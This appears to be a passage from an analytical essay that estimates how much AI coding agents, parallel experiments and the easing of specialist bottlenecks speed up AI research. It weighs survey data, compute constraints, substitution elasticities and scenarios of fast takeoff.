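|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

The uplift hardly changes with σ because the assumed coding speed-up has to match the eightfold total. If code is a poor replacement for other work, researchers will have moved most of their time out of coding, so AI must have made coding enormously faster for them to write eight times as much. If code is a good replacement, they will have moved time into coding, and a much smaller speed-up explains the total. The close agreement is partly luck, because the effect of σ nearly cancels out when code output grows about 7.4-fold, which is close to eight. For a much smaller increase in code, the uplift would depend more on σ.

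Kwa's result is more sensitive to the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. He chose one half because it was roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable. With the simple formula, a 70% share gives an uplift of about 4.3, and a 30% share gives about 1.9. If the share was less than a third, the uplift is below 2 even if every new line of code is as valuable as the old ones.

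The new lines are probably less valuable on average. AI may help more with low-stakes code than with high-stakes code, and allowing for this lowers Kwa's estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also use more lines to do the same thing. Among ten developers in an early METR experiment, completed changes were somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as long when AI was allowed. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as long as it needs to be, the real increase is about 4.4-fold and the uplift is around 2.

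Kwa doubts that wordier AI code explains much more than a doubling of code per person at Anthropic. Code per person was 2.5 times its old level in late 2025, when AI probably already wrote most of it, then rose to 5.8 times in the next quarter and eight times in the one after. Kwa's impression is that the newer models are not much wordier than the ones they replaced.

People also write code they would not have bothered with before. Kwa gives examples from METR, such as a tool that diagrams how a project's tasks depend on each other, or a complete rework of a project's statistics for a single check. In a more useful example, from Anthropic in April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. No one was going to spend that long on it, so the company gained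 a more reliable system rather than four years of research time.

Kwa's overall estimate is an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone. Others at METR disagree, including Nate Rush, who finds an uplift of 2 plausible but thinks Kwa infers too much from one metric. If AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5-fold than eightfold, and Kwa's simple formula then gives an uplift of about 1.6. Rush also worries about who counts as a contributor in Anthropic's figures, since an average over engineers, researchers and occasional coders may not be accurate for researchers.

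A reader who replied to Kwa raised a different problem. His team could test more product ideas more quickly, but it found good ones about as often as before. If research works the same way, a company could write much more useful, concise code and still make discoveries at nearly the old rate. Kwa's formula assumes that researchers who got so little from extra code would have stopped writing it, but they may have kept going because writing code with AI is easy and often fun.

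### What people report and what trials find

In March 2026, Anthropic also polled 130 employees on its research teams, and the median answer was that they produced around four times as much with its newest model as they would with no AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) had little confidence in an earlier staff survey that Anthropic used in a risk report, citing the small sample, the company's framing of the questions, and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions.

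Such answers can be very wrong, as METR itself has found. In early 2025 it ran a randomised trial in which experienced open-source developers could use AI on some of their tasks but not on others. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower.

The slowdown result is now out of date, because the developers were using models from early 2025 and many had little experience with AI tools. Neither is true of Anthropic's researchers in 2026. Kwa reports that METR later found it could no longer run such a trial because developers were too unwilling to work without AI. Participants in a later METR survey estimated their own uplift at around 2x. Still, the developers in the original trial misjudged how AI affected their speed, which is a good reason to discount the fourfold figure.

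In an OpenAI survey of 101 staff, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents, The Rundown AI reports. If they meant this as an even trade, six people with agents are worth about ten without them, so AI is equivalent to having about 1.7 times as many people. The equivalent gain in speed would be smaller, because ten people working side by side get less done than six people working 1.7 times as fast. The trade was hypothetical, but the implied gain is well below fourfold.

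A researcher uplift of about 2 fits this evidence better than one of 4, and anything from about 1.5 to 3 is plausible. Overall progress would speed up by less, because it also depends on compute. Kwa guesses that doubling the speed of overall progress would take an uplift of about 3.5, while Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates about 5.

### Human review becomes the constraint

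When AI writes most of the code, people spend more of their time checking it. Suppose an engineer spends four hours of a 40-hour week reviewing colleagues' code. If everyone starts producing eight times as much code and each line takes as long to review, she needs 32 hours. Engineers have to review faster, review less of the code or let AI do some of the reviewing.

Anthropic reports that human review has already become a bottleneck at the company. A Claude reviewer now checks every proposed code change for bugs and security flaws before it is merged. In a test on past changes, this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. It would have missed the rest, but this is still a useful gain because the bugs it caught had got past some very good engineers.

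Research results are harder to check than code because there may be no test that a wrong result would fail. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results from an internal model. The next day it withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to The Rundown AI. Mathematics is unusually easy to check, since a computer can verify a formal proof. But checking a claim that a new training method works better may require another expensive experiment.

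People also have to monitor the agents as they work. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems flags about 100,000 agent transcripts a week, and about 50 of them reach a human reviewer, according to IT之家. A company could move faster by trusting AI to do nearly all the checking, but an error that both the agent and the AI reviewer missed could spread through a lot of later work before anyone noticed.

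### How the gains compound

This mechanism compounds because a better model can do longer tasks and more of the work, which brings the next model sooner. In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes. A year later, Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed tasks of about an hour and a half, and a year after that, Claude Opus 4.6 managed 12-hour tasks. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding work at Anthropic rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026.

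Under Amdahl's law, each equal increase in AI's share of the work speeds up research more than the last. If AI makes the work it takes on ten times faster, raising its share from 50% to 60% makes research about 20% faster. Raising it from 80% to 90% makes research 47% faster, and raising it from 90% to 100% makes research 90% faster.

Suppose a new model takes 12 months to develop without AI, and that human work is the only thing that takes time. If AI speeds up half of that work tenfold, the next model takes 6.6 months. If that model can speed up 80% of the work, its successor takes 3.4 months, and if that successor can speed up 90%, the third model takes 2.3 months. Development would then be more than five times as fast as it was without AI. But if the speedup stayed at tenfold, development time could not fall below 1.2 months, so the compounding would end soon after AI had taken over all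 the work.

Real progress could slow down earlier, because the last tasks are probably the hardest to automate. Researchers hand over work that they can describe clearly and check easily, and keep the decisions about which problems matter and which results to believe. If AI took as long to go from 80% of the work to 90% as it had taken to reach 80%, the biggest gains would come late. Anthropic argues that the acceleration would continue even if Claude never became good at these decisions, since each person could direct far more work. But Amdahl's law limits this acceleration. If the decisions take 5% of the original time and never get faster, this channel can speed up research at most 20-fold, which would still be more than enough for a fast takeoff.

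The more immediate limit is that research also takes time beyond the human work. If the imaginary project also includes 100 hours of waiting for training runs, during which the researcher has nothing else to do, it originally takes 200 hours. Cutting the researcher's part from 100 hours to 28 reduces the total to 128, so making the human work about 3.6 times faster makes the whole project less than 1.6 times faster.

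## More experiments at once

The researcher in the last example spent 100 hours waiting for training runs, and faster coding did not shorten them. But she could run other experiments in the meantime, with agents monitoring them. This second mechanism gives a team more results each week, even though no single experiment finishes sooner.

Suppose a researcher can manage two experiments at a time and each takes a week, so she runs about 100 a year. If agents let her manage 20 at a time, she can run about 1,000 a year, provided the company has enough chips. Progress would be ten times faster only if none of the extra experiments had to wait for an earlier result, and if she learned as much from each of them as from each of the first 100.

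### Experiments that have to wait

Some experiments are independent of each other. For example, a team can look for the best learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the network, by training ten copies of a small model at once with different rates. Other experiments depend on earlier results. There is little point in fine-tuning a new network design until someone has shown that it trains at all. If a project needs 12 week-long experiments and all are independent, a team with enough chips can finish in a week. If the experiments fall into three rounds of four, with each round depending on the previous one, the team needs three weeks. If each experiment depends on the one before, the team needs 12 weeks.

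With extra chips, a team can spend less time waiting for results. If each experiment takes a week and has two possible outcomes, the team can start the follow-up for both outcomes before the result is in. Running three rounds at once this way takes one week instead of three, but it requires seven experiments instead of three. Ten rounds would require 1,023 experiments instead of ten, so working ahead is practical only for a round or two.

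Agents also shorten the gaps between experiments, which helps small, quick experiments far more than large, slow ones. Suppose a researcher needs two days to read a result and set up the next experiment, and an agent needs an hour. With the agent, a chain of one-hour experiments goes about 25 times as fast, but a chain of week-long experiments goes only about 1.3 times as fast, because the runs themselves take most of the time.

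### The parallelisation penalty

Even when researchers can work at the same time, each extra one adds less than the last. Researchers have some of the same ideas, they pursue the most promising leads first, and a bigger group spends more time keeping its members informed. This effect is called the parallelisation penalty, and the exponent λ in the formula for software progress measures it. If λ is 0.5, ten times as many researchers make progress about 3.2 times as fast, and a tenfold speedup requires 100 times as many researchers.

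Extra speed does not have this drawback. If a team's members and experiments all became ten times faster, the team would go through the same steps in the same order in a tenth of the time. But faster thinking by researchers doesn't shorten a training run.

The penalty for AI agents could be smaller or larger than for people. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that new copies of a model start with everything the others know and can share code and experiment logs without years of training. But they also have the same blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have been slower to develop quantum mechanics than one Einstein working with one Niels Bohr. He expects that companies will eventually be able to make teams of agents more varied than human teams, though agent teams are much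 less varied today.

The formula also sets no upper limit on the speed of research, which Trammell considers implausible. With λ at 0.5, a million times as many researchers would do a year's research in under nine hours, although many single experiments take longer than that. He argues, for example, that no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, make and test improvements, probably several times over.

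He therefore adds another ingredient, parallelisation technology, meaning the tools and methods researchers use to divide up work, coordinate it and combine the results. Anthropic's software for running teams of agents is an example. Suppose a company has a million agents but its tools can keep only 10,000 usefully busy. Doubling the number of agents would achieve nothing until the tools improved.

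Growth after full automation then depends on how fast these tools improve. If they keep up with the growing supply of AI labour, the limit never matters and the usual models hold. If they fall behind that supply but still improve faster than the technology as a whole, an explosion still happens, but more slowly. If they improve only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate but can't make it accelerate indefinitely.

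A single large increase could still be enough for a fast takeoff. Trammell thinks replacing human researchers with AI could produce a large one-time jump in how many researchers can usefully work together. Nobody knows how large, because the question has barely been studied. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents a fixed period to work on the same problem, such as making a small language model train more efficiently, and seeing when the extra agents start to duplicate each other's work.

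### The compute objection

A company that solved every problem of coordination would still need chips to run the experiments. The objection that compute will hold back a software-driven takeoff has four premises:

1. An idea has to work in experiments before a company can rely on it.
2. A fixed stock of chips can do only a fixed amount of testing in a year.
3. More AI labour does not add chips.
4. AI labour cannot make each test much cheaper or much more informative.

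If all four are true, most of the extra AI labour ends up waiting for compute.

Experiments are necessary, but some improvements need much less testing than others. For example, an agent that speeds up existing training code can often check its work in minutes.

AI companies would struggle to ease the limit on testing by reallocating chips, because research already uses most of them. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, with only about $500 million going to the final training runs of released models. The rest went to experiments, generating training data and other research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites similar ratios for Chinese companies. If OpenAI had cancelled its final training runs and used their compute for research instead, its research compute would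 have grown by only about 11%.

AI labour also uses chips that could have run experiments. Cunningham and colleagues quote a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute spent running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must have started at 1% or less, so agents were taking very little compute from experiments at the beginning of the year. But that share can't keep growing at this rate for long without taking a lot of compute from them.

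Most of the disagreement is about the last premise. Suppose a company has 1,000 units of experiment compute, enough for ten near-frontier runs, which are almost as big as the final training run and take 100 units each. Bugs ruin two of the runs, so the company gets eight results, and five of those eight runs were clearly failing by the halfway point. Agents that caught every bug beforehand and stopped every failing run halfway would cut the average compute per result to about 69 units, so the company would get 14 or 15 results instead of eight. This is a useful gain, but better agents can't repeat it once there are no bugs left to catch.

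The same 1,000 units would also be enough for 10,000 small runs of 0.1 units each. Human researchers would struggle to set up and analyse that many, but agents could do it.

### Do small experiments predict large ones?

Suppose the company has 100 ideas, and one of them works at full size. If it picks ten at random for near-frontier runs, it has a 10% chance of finding the good one. If it first does a small run for every idea, that takes ten units in total and leaves enough for nine large runs. Suppose a good idea has a 90% chance of passing the small test and a bad one has a 10% chance. About 11 ideas would then remain, and trying nine of them in large runs would give the company about a 75% chance of finding the good one. If small runs didn't help predict the results of large ones, the chance would be 9%, slightly worse than without the small runs.

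Adding more small runs doesn't help in the same way. Suppose agents produce 1,000 ideas, of which ten are good, and give each a small run. More than 100 ideas pass, but the company can still do only nine large runs. On average it would find about 0.75 good ideas this way, the same as before. The company would gain much more from making its small tests more accurate. If only one bad idea in 100 passed, about 19 ideas would remain, and the company would find more than four good ones on average with its nine large runs.

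The evidence on how well small tests work is mixed. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and more research could plausibly improve these methods. But some techniques do nothing for small models. In an interview for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), an AI researcher gave the example of training a model on human ratings of its answers, which works with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-2. A lab with only GPT-2-sized models could have tested the method thousands of times and concluded that it was useless.

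The biggest ideas may be the hardest to test with little compute. A University of Chicago team, writing for Epoch AI, reviewed the literature and ran some small tests. It found that the largest past algorithmic advances had needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. If this continues, agents running thousands of small experiments would find many minor improvements but miss some major ones.

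The problem is worse if experiments have to grow along with frontier training runs. If a company gets ten times as many chips but its final training run also becomes ten times bigger, it can still do only ten near-frontier runs. Chan and colleagues point out that more efficient algorithms don't change this, because they help experiments and final runs equally.

The company could do more near-frontier runs if it aimed for a smaller final model. If it planned a final run of about ten units instead of 100, it could do 100 near-frontier runs instead of ten. But the extra experiments would have to make its algorithms ten times more efficient just to make up for the smaller final run.

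### Can labour replace compute?

The σ in Kwa's calculation is the elasticity of substitution, which can also describe how easily labour replaces compute. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, and companies respond by using 2% more compute per researcher, σ is 2. Inputs are called substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. With complements, the scarcer input limits output.

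The usual formula is:

research effort = (γ × K^ρ + (1−γ) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

K is experiment compute, L is labour (human or AI), and γ is the weight on compute. When σ is 1, this becomes the Cobb-Douglas form, K^γ × L^(1−γ), the simpler of Kwa's two formulas. The table shows how much research effort would grow if compute stayed fixed and both inputs had equal weight. It ignores the parallelisation penalty.

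| σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0.83 | 2.8 times | 10 times | 32 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 32 times | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 times | 266 times | no limit |

Whether σ is 0.83 or 1 makes little difference with ten times the labour, but with unlimited labour, the pace of progress has a ceiling only if σ is 0.83. Data from ordinary times, when labour grows a few-fold a year, may therefore be of little use for predicting what would happen after full automation. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* works through a similar example, in which even an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI could make software progress only about 30 times faster. This would rule out endless acceleration, but a 30-fold speedup would still be a very fast takeoff.

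Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out how the conditions for an explosion on a fixed stock of chips depend on σ. If σ is above 1, r has to be above 1, as usual. If σ is exactly 1, r has to be above 1/(1−γ). With compute making up two thirds of the input, that threshold is 3, which is why *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* cuts its estimates by a factor of three. If σ is below 1, an explosion can happen only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, because human researchers could then have caused an explosion without AI.

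To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected wages, staff numbers and compute prices for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, giving 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They fitted two models to these data. The first treats all experiment compute alike and gives a σ of 2.58, so labour and compute are strong substitutes. The second counts how many frontier-size experiments a company can run and gives −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative σ, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without more frontier experiments.

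The models give different results because the first uses the price of a unit of compute and the second uses the price of a frontier-size experiment. If compute becomes ten times cheaper while the frontier training run becomes 100 times bigger, a unit of compute costs a tenth as much, but a frontier-size experiment costs ten times as much. Over the decade in the data, companies spent a growing share of their budgets on compute. Under the first model, they were buying more of something that had become cheaper, which suggests that compute can replace other inputs. Under the second, they were spending more on something that had become more expensive, which suggests that they couldn't manage without it.

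Neither estimate is solid. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much for research as for training. Epoch AI's later estimate for OpenAI in 2024 implies about nine times as much. A constant error would not affect σ, but a ratio that changed over time would. The assumption hurts the second model most, because it implies that every company could run the same number of frontier experiments every year. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this model's estimate could be badly wrong. In the first model, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when they calculated the price of compute differently, and a σ of 0.89 would make labour and compute mild complements.

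History provides a rough check on the first model. Compute for AI experiments has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012, while the number of researchers has grown far less. If σ were well below 1 for compute in general, a shortage of researchers should have made extra chips nearly useless long ago, but it didn't. This doesn't rule out the second model, because frontier runs have grown too, so companies may not be able to do any more near-frontier experiments than before.

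Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They suggest that companies give teams random amounts of labour and compute and compare the results, perhaps using AI labour to keep the cost down. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### What researchers expect

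Forethought asked five current or former researchers at leading AI companies to imagine each employee replaced by 30 AI copies that have the same skills but think 30 times faster. In this scenario, compute for experiments would keep growing at its usual rate, and the company would have enough extra chips to run the copies. With λ at 0.5 and no shortage of compute, this much labour would speed up research about 160 times. The researchers' guesses were far lower, mostly because they expected the copies to have to wait for experiments.

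| Researcher | Overall pace of AI progress | Gain from better experiment design | Gain from using smaller experiments where possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 3 times | 15% | 5% |
| 2 | about 3.3 times | less than from fixing all bugs | more than from fixing all bugs |
| 3 | 20 times | 2 to 4 times | 10 times |
| 4 | 2.5 to 10 times | 2 to 5 times | "massively speeds things up" |
| 5 | 3 to 10 times | 10% to 15% | 15% to 20% |

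The two right-hand columns cover only the experimental part of a project. The researchers' guesses about these gains ranged from almost nothing to enormous, so even people who ran such experiments for a living disagreed about the last premise of the compute objection. The sample was tiny, came from the interviewers' own contacts, and dates from March 2024, before agents did much of this work. Compute kept growing in the scenario, so the guesses would presumably have been lower for a fixed stock of chips.

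Some forecasters think such guesses are too low, and use a thought experiment to argue why. A normal company has a year, 4,000 researchers and ten million chips. A slow company has only a week and 800 researchers, who are less talented, but it has 50 times as many chips, so both can do the same total amount of computing. Most people would expect the slow company to achieve much less, perhaps as much as the normal one does in five weeks. An automated company has the same total compute as the normal one but 50 times as many researchers, all of them excellent and working 50 times as fast. The forecasters argue that if a shortage of labour holds the slow company back so much, the extra labour should help the automated company greatly.

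The argument assumes that adding labour helps about as much as removing it hurts, which isn't true when labour and compute are complements. In the formula above, with σ at 0.5, cutting labour to a tenth makes research 5.5 times slower, but multiplying it by ten makes research only 1.8 times faster. Supporters reply that there is no reason to think the gains from labour run out at exactly today's level. But companies choose how to split their spending between staff and chips, and if they choose well, they already have about as many researchers as their chips can keep productive. However, no company today can hire people who work 50 times as fast, however much it pays, so current staffing shows little about what such workers would be worth.

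The slow company would also struggle for reasons unrelated to labour. Its methods would come from an industry with far fewer chips per researcher, and it could not fit a months-long training run into a week. The thought experiment is a good reason to doubt that extra labour would be nearly useless, but we can't use it to work out whether progress would be three times faster or 20 times faster.

### Choosing better experiments

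If compute is scarce, research taste, the skill of choosing which questions and experiments are worth the effort, becomes more valuable because it can substitute for more chips. If one researcher's ideas work one time in 20 and another's work one time in 100, the first can expect as many successes from ten large runs as the second can from 50.

It is unclear how much AI could improve the choice of experiments. One of Forethought's interviewees said that many people are already excellent at choosing them, and that noise in the results limits how much better anyone could get. Another interviewee thought that a few experiments are worth far more than all the others. If so, an AI that could recognise them would save a great deal of compute. AI could also read the entire research literature, which no person can do.

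Anthropic has tested whether its models can choose a better next step than its researchers. It took 129 moments from sessions in early 2026 when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful direction. It showed Claude models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

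Anthropic deliberately chose moments when its researchers had gone wrong, so the 64% does not show that Mythos Preview has better taste than they do. The judge also knew how the researcher's choice had turned out, while nobody had tried the model's suggestion. When Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, it judged the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time. If both results hold more widely, Mythos Preview would make better choices than researchers overall only if researchers went wrong in more than two thirds of their decisions.

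The improvement between the models is more informative because all the models faced the same moments, although it amounts to only about 17 extra wins. It suggests that AI is becoming a useful second opinion for researchers who know they are stuck. To save a lot of compute, AI would also have to recognise when a researcher is on the wrong track, without overruling good choices.

### What running more experiments has achieved

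Researchers were automating experiments on a large scale long before they had AI agents. In 2016, Barret Zoph and Quoc Le at Google built a program that designed neural networks, trained them, and used the results to propose better ones, a method called neural architecture search. The program trained 12,800 networks, using 800 chips at once. By 2018, Zoph, Le and several colleagues had cut the computation needed by a factor of about 1,000 by letting the candidate networks share trained parts instead of training each one from scratch. But in 2019, Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar found that a well-run random search did at least as well as the 2018 method on two standard tests.

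This example supports both sides of the compute debate. A clever idea replaced 99.9% of the compute, and the objection is that labour can't do this on a large scale. But the automated search did little better than random choice, probably because people had already chosen a good set of designs to search. Agents can do better, since they can read earlier results and reason about why a design failed. One of Forethought's interviewees expected AI to have more intuition than these search programs, but thought the benefit would be limited until it could also plan and prioritise research as well as people.

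In a more recent case, the Claude agents that worked on supervising stronger models designed every experiment themselves and used only about $22 of compute per hour of agent time. Experiments this cheap let a company try many ideas at once, but they carry the usual risk that results won't hold for full-size models, and these results held only partly.

A growing number of OpenAI researchers run four or more agents at once, and the company ran a record number of experiments in August 2026. That record is hard to interpret because OpenAI's compute is also growing. Epoch AI reports that the company committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025, though some of this serves customers. A simple count also gives a five-minute test the same weight as a month-long training run, so the number of experiments could rise a lot while the amount learned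 rises much less.

On August 7, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model to research environments with higher security. Over the following week, compute for reinforcement learning on models of Astra's class fell by 59%. Researchers quickly moved other work onto the freed chips, which made up for about 85% of the drop. They evidently had plenty of other experiments ready to run and were short of compute. In 2024, one of Forethought's interviewees had already described a backlog of experiments waiting for compute. Agents that propose more experiments will help such a company only if their ideas are better than the ones already waiting, or take less compute to test.

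## Scarce specialist skills become plentiful

A shortage of specialists also delays experiments. A researcher may have a good idea and enough chips to test it, but need code that only a handful of colleagues can write. A step that holds up a project because few people can do it well is a specialist bottleneck. The third channel is AI doing such steps on demand.

When AI speeds up ordinary work, the gain is roughly the hours it saves. Ending a specialist bottleneck can be worth far more, because months of other people's work may be waiting on a few hours of an expert's time. It can also let a company start work that it had nobody to do. For example, a company whose engineers can program only Nvidia's chips can't make good use of a cheap supply of another maker's chips until someone rewrites the company's software for those chips. Agents that could do this would ease shortages of both compute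 and expertise.

### A queue for five experts

Suppose an AI laboratory of 500 people has five experts in low-level chip code. Their colleagues send them 20 requests a week, and each request takes an expert half a week on average, so the five finish only 10 a week. After ten weeks, 100 requests are waiting, and a new request would wait another ten weeks. In practice, many people would stop asking and either put up with slow code or drop the idea.

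Now suppose AI handles half of the requests. This saves 200 hours of expert work a week, or 1% of the laboratory's 20,000 working hours, but twice as many requests get done. If the laboratory starts 80 projects a week and 20 of them need this kind of code, it can now finish all 80 instead of 70, a 14% increase in output.

The experts would still have no slack, because they would be receiving exactly as many requests as they can handle. A little more help from AI would then shorten the wait greatly. The table shows the average wait once the old backlog is gone, calculated with a standard formula for queues in which requests arrive at random and take varying amounts of time.

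| Requests AI handles, out of 20 | Requests left for the experts | Average wait for an expert |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | grows by about a week every week |
| 10 | 10 | still grows, but slowly |
| 11 | 9 | about 4 working days |
| 12 | 8 | about 1.4 working days |
| 15 | 5 | about 1 hour |

Each request that AI takes over saves the same 20 hours on average, but the eleventh shortens the wait far more than the fifteenth.

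If AI handles all 20 requests, nobody waits for an expert, and the experts can work on their own problems. The next queue forms wherever there is least spare capacity. If the team that adds new code to the main training system can take only 15 changes a week, the laboratory completes only 15 requests a week. Demand would probably also rise, because people who had given up asking would start again. If requests rose to 100 a week and each needed two hours of expert review, reviewing would fill the experts' entire week.

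This has already happened in computer security, where finding serious vulnerabilities used to be the scarce skill. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 of them in important software within weeks, and that defenders now struggle to patch them fast enough. Anthropic staff working with Claude also come up with far more ideas and tools than they can pursue. The company suggests that spotting and fixing the next bottleneck may become an organisation's most important skill.

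### Why one weak step matters so much

The economist Michael Kremer gave a formal account of weak steps in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993). The name comes from the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, when almost everything else on board was working. In a simplified version of his model, a product goes through n steps, and the quality of each is a number q between 0 and 1:

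output = full value × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

With ten steps at 0.95, the product is about 60% of its full value. If one step falls to 0.5, the product drops to 32%. Restoring the weak step to 0.95 would raise output by 90%, while perfecting any of the other nine would raise it by about 5%. OpenAI similarly says that progress in its own research depends on researchers getting every step right, from designing an improvement to catching bugs during training.

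In this model, improving a weak step adds more value as the other steps get better. If the other nine are all at 0.8, raising the weak one from 0.5 to 0.95 adds 6% of the product's full value. If AI has raised those nine to 0.95, the same improvement adds 28%. Specialists whose work AI can't do therefore become more valuable as AI gets better at the other steps.

Specialists are scarce partly because expertise takes longer to acquire as knowledge accumulates. The economist Benjamin Jones (not the Charles Jones behind the growth formula) called this the "burden of knowledge" in a 2009 paper. Newcomers to a growing field must study longer or learn a narrower part of it, and those who specialise need larger teams to do anything new. In American patent records, Jones found that inventors were getting their first patent at older ages, switching fields less often and working in bigger teams.

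A model that knew chip code, statistics and network design could do a project that would otherwise pass between several people. If each handover meant waiting three working days, a project with four handovers would lose 12. AI could therefore remove one main reason innovation slows as a field matures, but it would not remove the other, which is that researchers have already found the easy ideas.

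### Code that runs fast on chips

The chip code in the example is a specialist bottleneck. A kernel is a small program that makes a chip perform one operation, such as multiplying two grids of numbers. Most researchers never write one, because software libraries such as PyTorch supply ready-made kernels for common operations. If a new idea needs an unusual operation, someone has to write a kernel for it, which means working out which numbers to keep in the chip's small, fast memory and when to fetch the rest from its large, slow memory. A poor kernel can give the right answer while leaving most of the chip idle, so a researcher may reject a good idea because it looks too slow.

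New chips also make some of this expertise outdated. FlashAttention-2, a popular kernel for a central operation in transformers, used only 35% of the capacity of Nvidia's H100 chip. In July 2024, nearly two years after Nvidia began shipping the H100, Jay Shah, Tri Dao and colleagues published a version that used up to 75%.

In early 2025, AI could not do much of this work. *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo et al., 2025) tested models on 250 tasks, and even the best models matched the speed of PyTorch's standard code less than 20% of the time. METR soon achieved an average speed-up of about 1.8 times on a selection of these tasks by giving models more attempts and more feedback.

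Models have improved quickly since then. On Anthropic's training-code test, Claude's average speed-up rose from about 3 times to about 52 times in under a year. A skilled person needs up to a working day to reach 4 times.

Real training would not become 52 times faster. Anthropic warns that the speed-up depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. A 52-fold gain requires about 98% of the original running time to be avoidable, and companies don't run their largest training jobs on code that wasteful. When Meta trained its Llama 3 models in 2024, its chips did useful calculations at around 40% of their theoretical top speed, so perfect code could have made the same calculations at most 2.5 times faster. The test also doesn't show that Claude is 13 times as good as the person, since someone with a whole week could presumably achieve more than a 4-fold speed-up.

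Agents have also improved code that people had already tuned heavily. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the shortest time, with each record building on the last. Between late 2025 and early 2026, people working with AI agents set four records, two of which involved better kernels. Intology's agent Locus combined parts of a calculation into one kernel, and Aster Lab's agent Aster improved how a kernel reads memory. Both were specialised systems for machine-learning research, so an ordinary coding assistant might not have done as well. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve has also sped up kernels that the company uses to train its Gemini models.

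### Troubleshooting and serving code

The best evidence that queues are getting shorter comes from technical support at OpenAI, where researchers now ask other teams for help less often. OpenAI knows of no other human-run support channel that has taken on these requests. In *The Work Now Within Reach*, Friar (2026), the company's chief financial officer, writes that agents now resolve infrastructure problems that used to need specialist support. She relies on the same internal research, however, so this is not independent confirmation. The drop in requests also shows only that researchers accepted the agents' answers, some of which may have been wrong.

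Agents are much less reliable at some other specialist work. OpenAI estimated that from 1 August to 18 October 2026, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

At a 25% success rate, AI would complete five of the imaginary laboratory's 20 weekly requests. The experts would get the other 15, and their backlog would still grow by five a week. At 79%, only about four requests a week would reach the experts, and they would have more than half their time free.

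AI can far outperform a skilled person on Anthropic's test but fail at three quarters of serving tasks. One likely reason is that a computer can check every attempt at the test for speed and correctness, so Claude can keep trying. If attempts at a serving task were independent and a computer could recognise success, four attempts would raise the success rate from 25% to 68%, and eight would raise it to 90%. But serving code has to work inside a large system with unpredictable demand, which makes success harder to recognise, and an agent that has misunderstood the system once will probably misunderstand it again. The tasks may also differ in difficulty, because researchers choose what to delegate.

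An agent that usually fails can still be valuable if an expert can pick out its successes. According to Friar, GPT-5.6 Sol helped improve the software that serves OpenAI's models, cutting serving costs by 20%. The same money therefore buys 25% more output. The engineers who worked with the model presumably deserve some of the credit, but they did not need it to succeed every time.

### Chip design

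Designing the chips themselves takes even rarer skills. One step, called floorplanning, is deciding where to put the blocks of circuitry on a chip, and it can take engineers months. In 2021, Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google reported in *Nature* that an AI system, later named AlphaChip, could produce layouts in under six hours that were at least as good as those of human experts.

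Other researchers disputed this. A team at the University of California San Diego tried to reproduce the method and found that older automated techniques often did better. Google's researchers replied that the team had skipped an important stage of training and used far too little compute. Google says it has used AlphaChip in three generations of its AI chips, and that on the third, the wiring in the blocks AlphaChip placed was about 6% shorter than in human designs. Even by Google's account, this is a modest improvement to one step of chip design.

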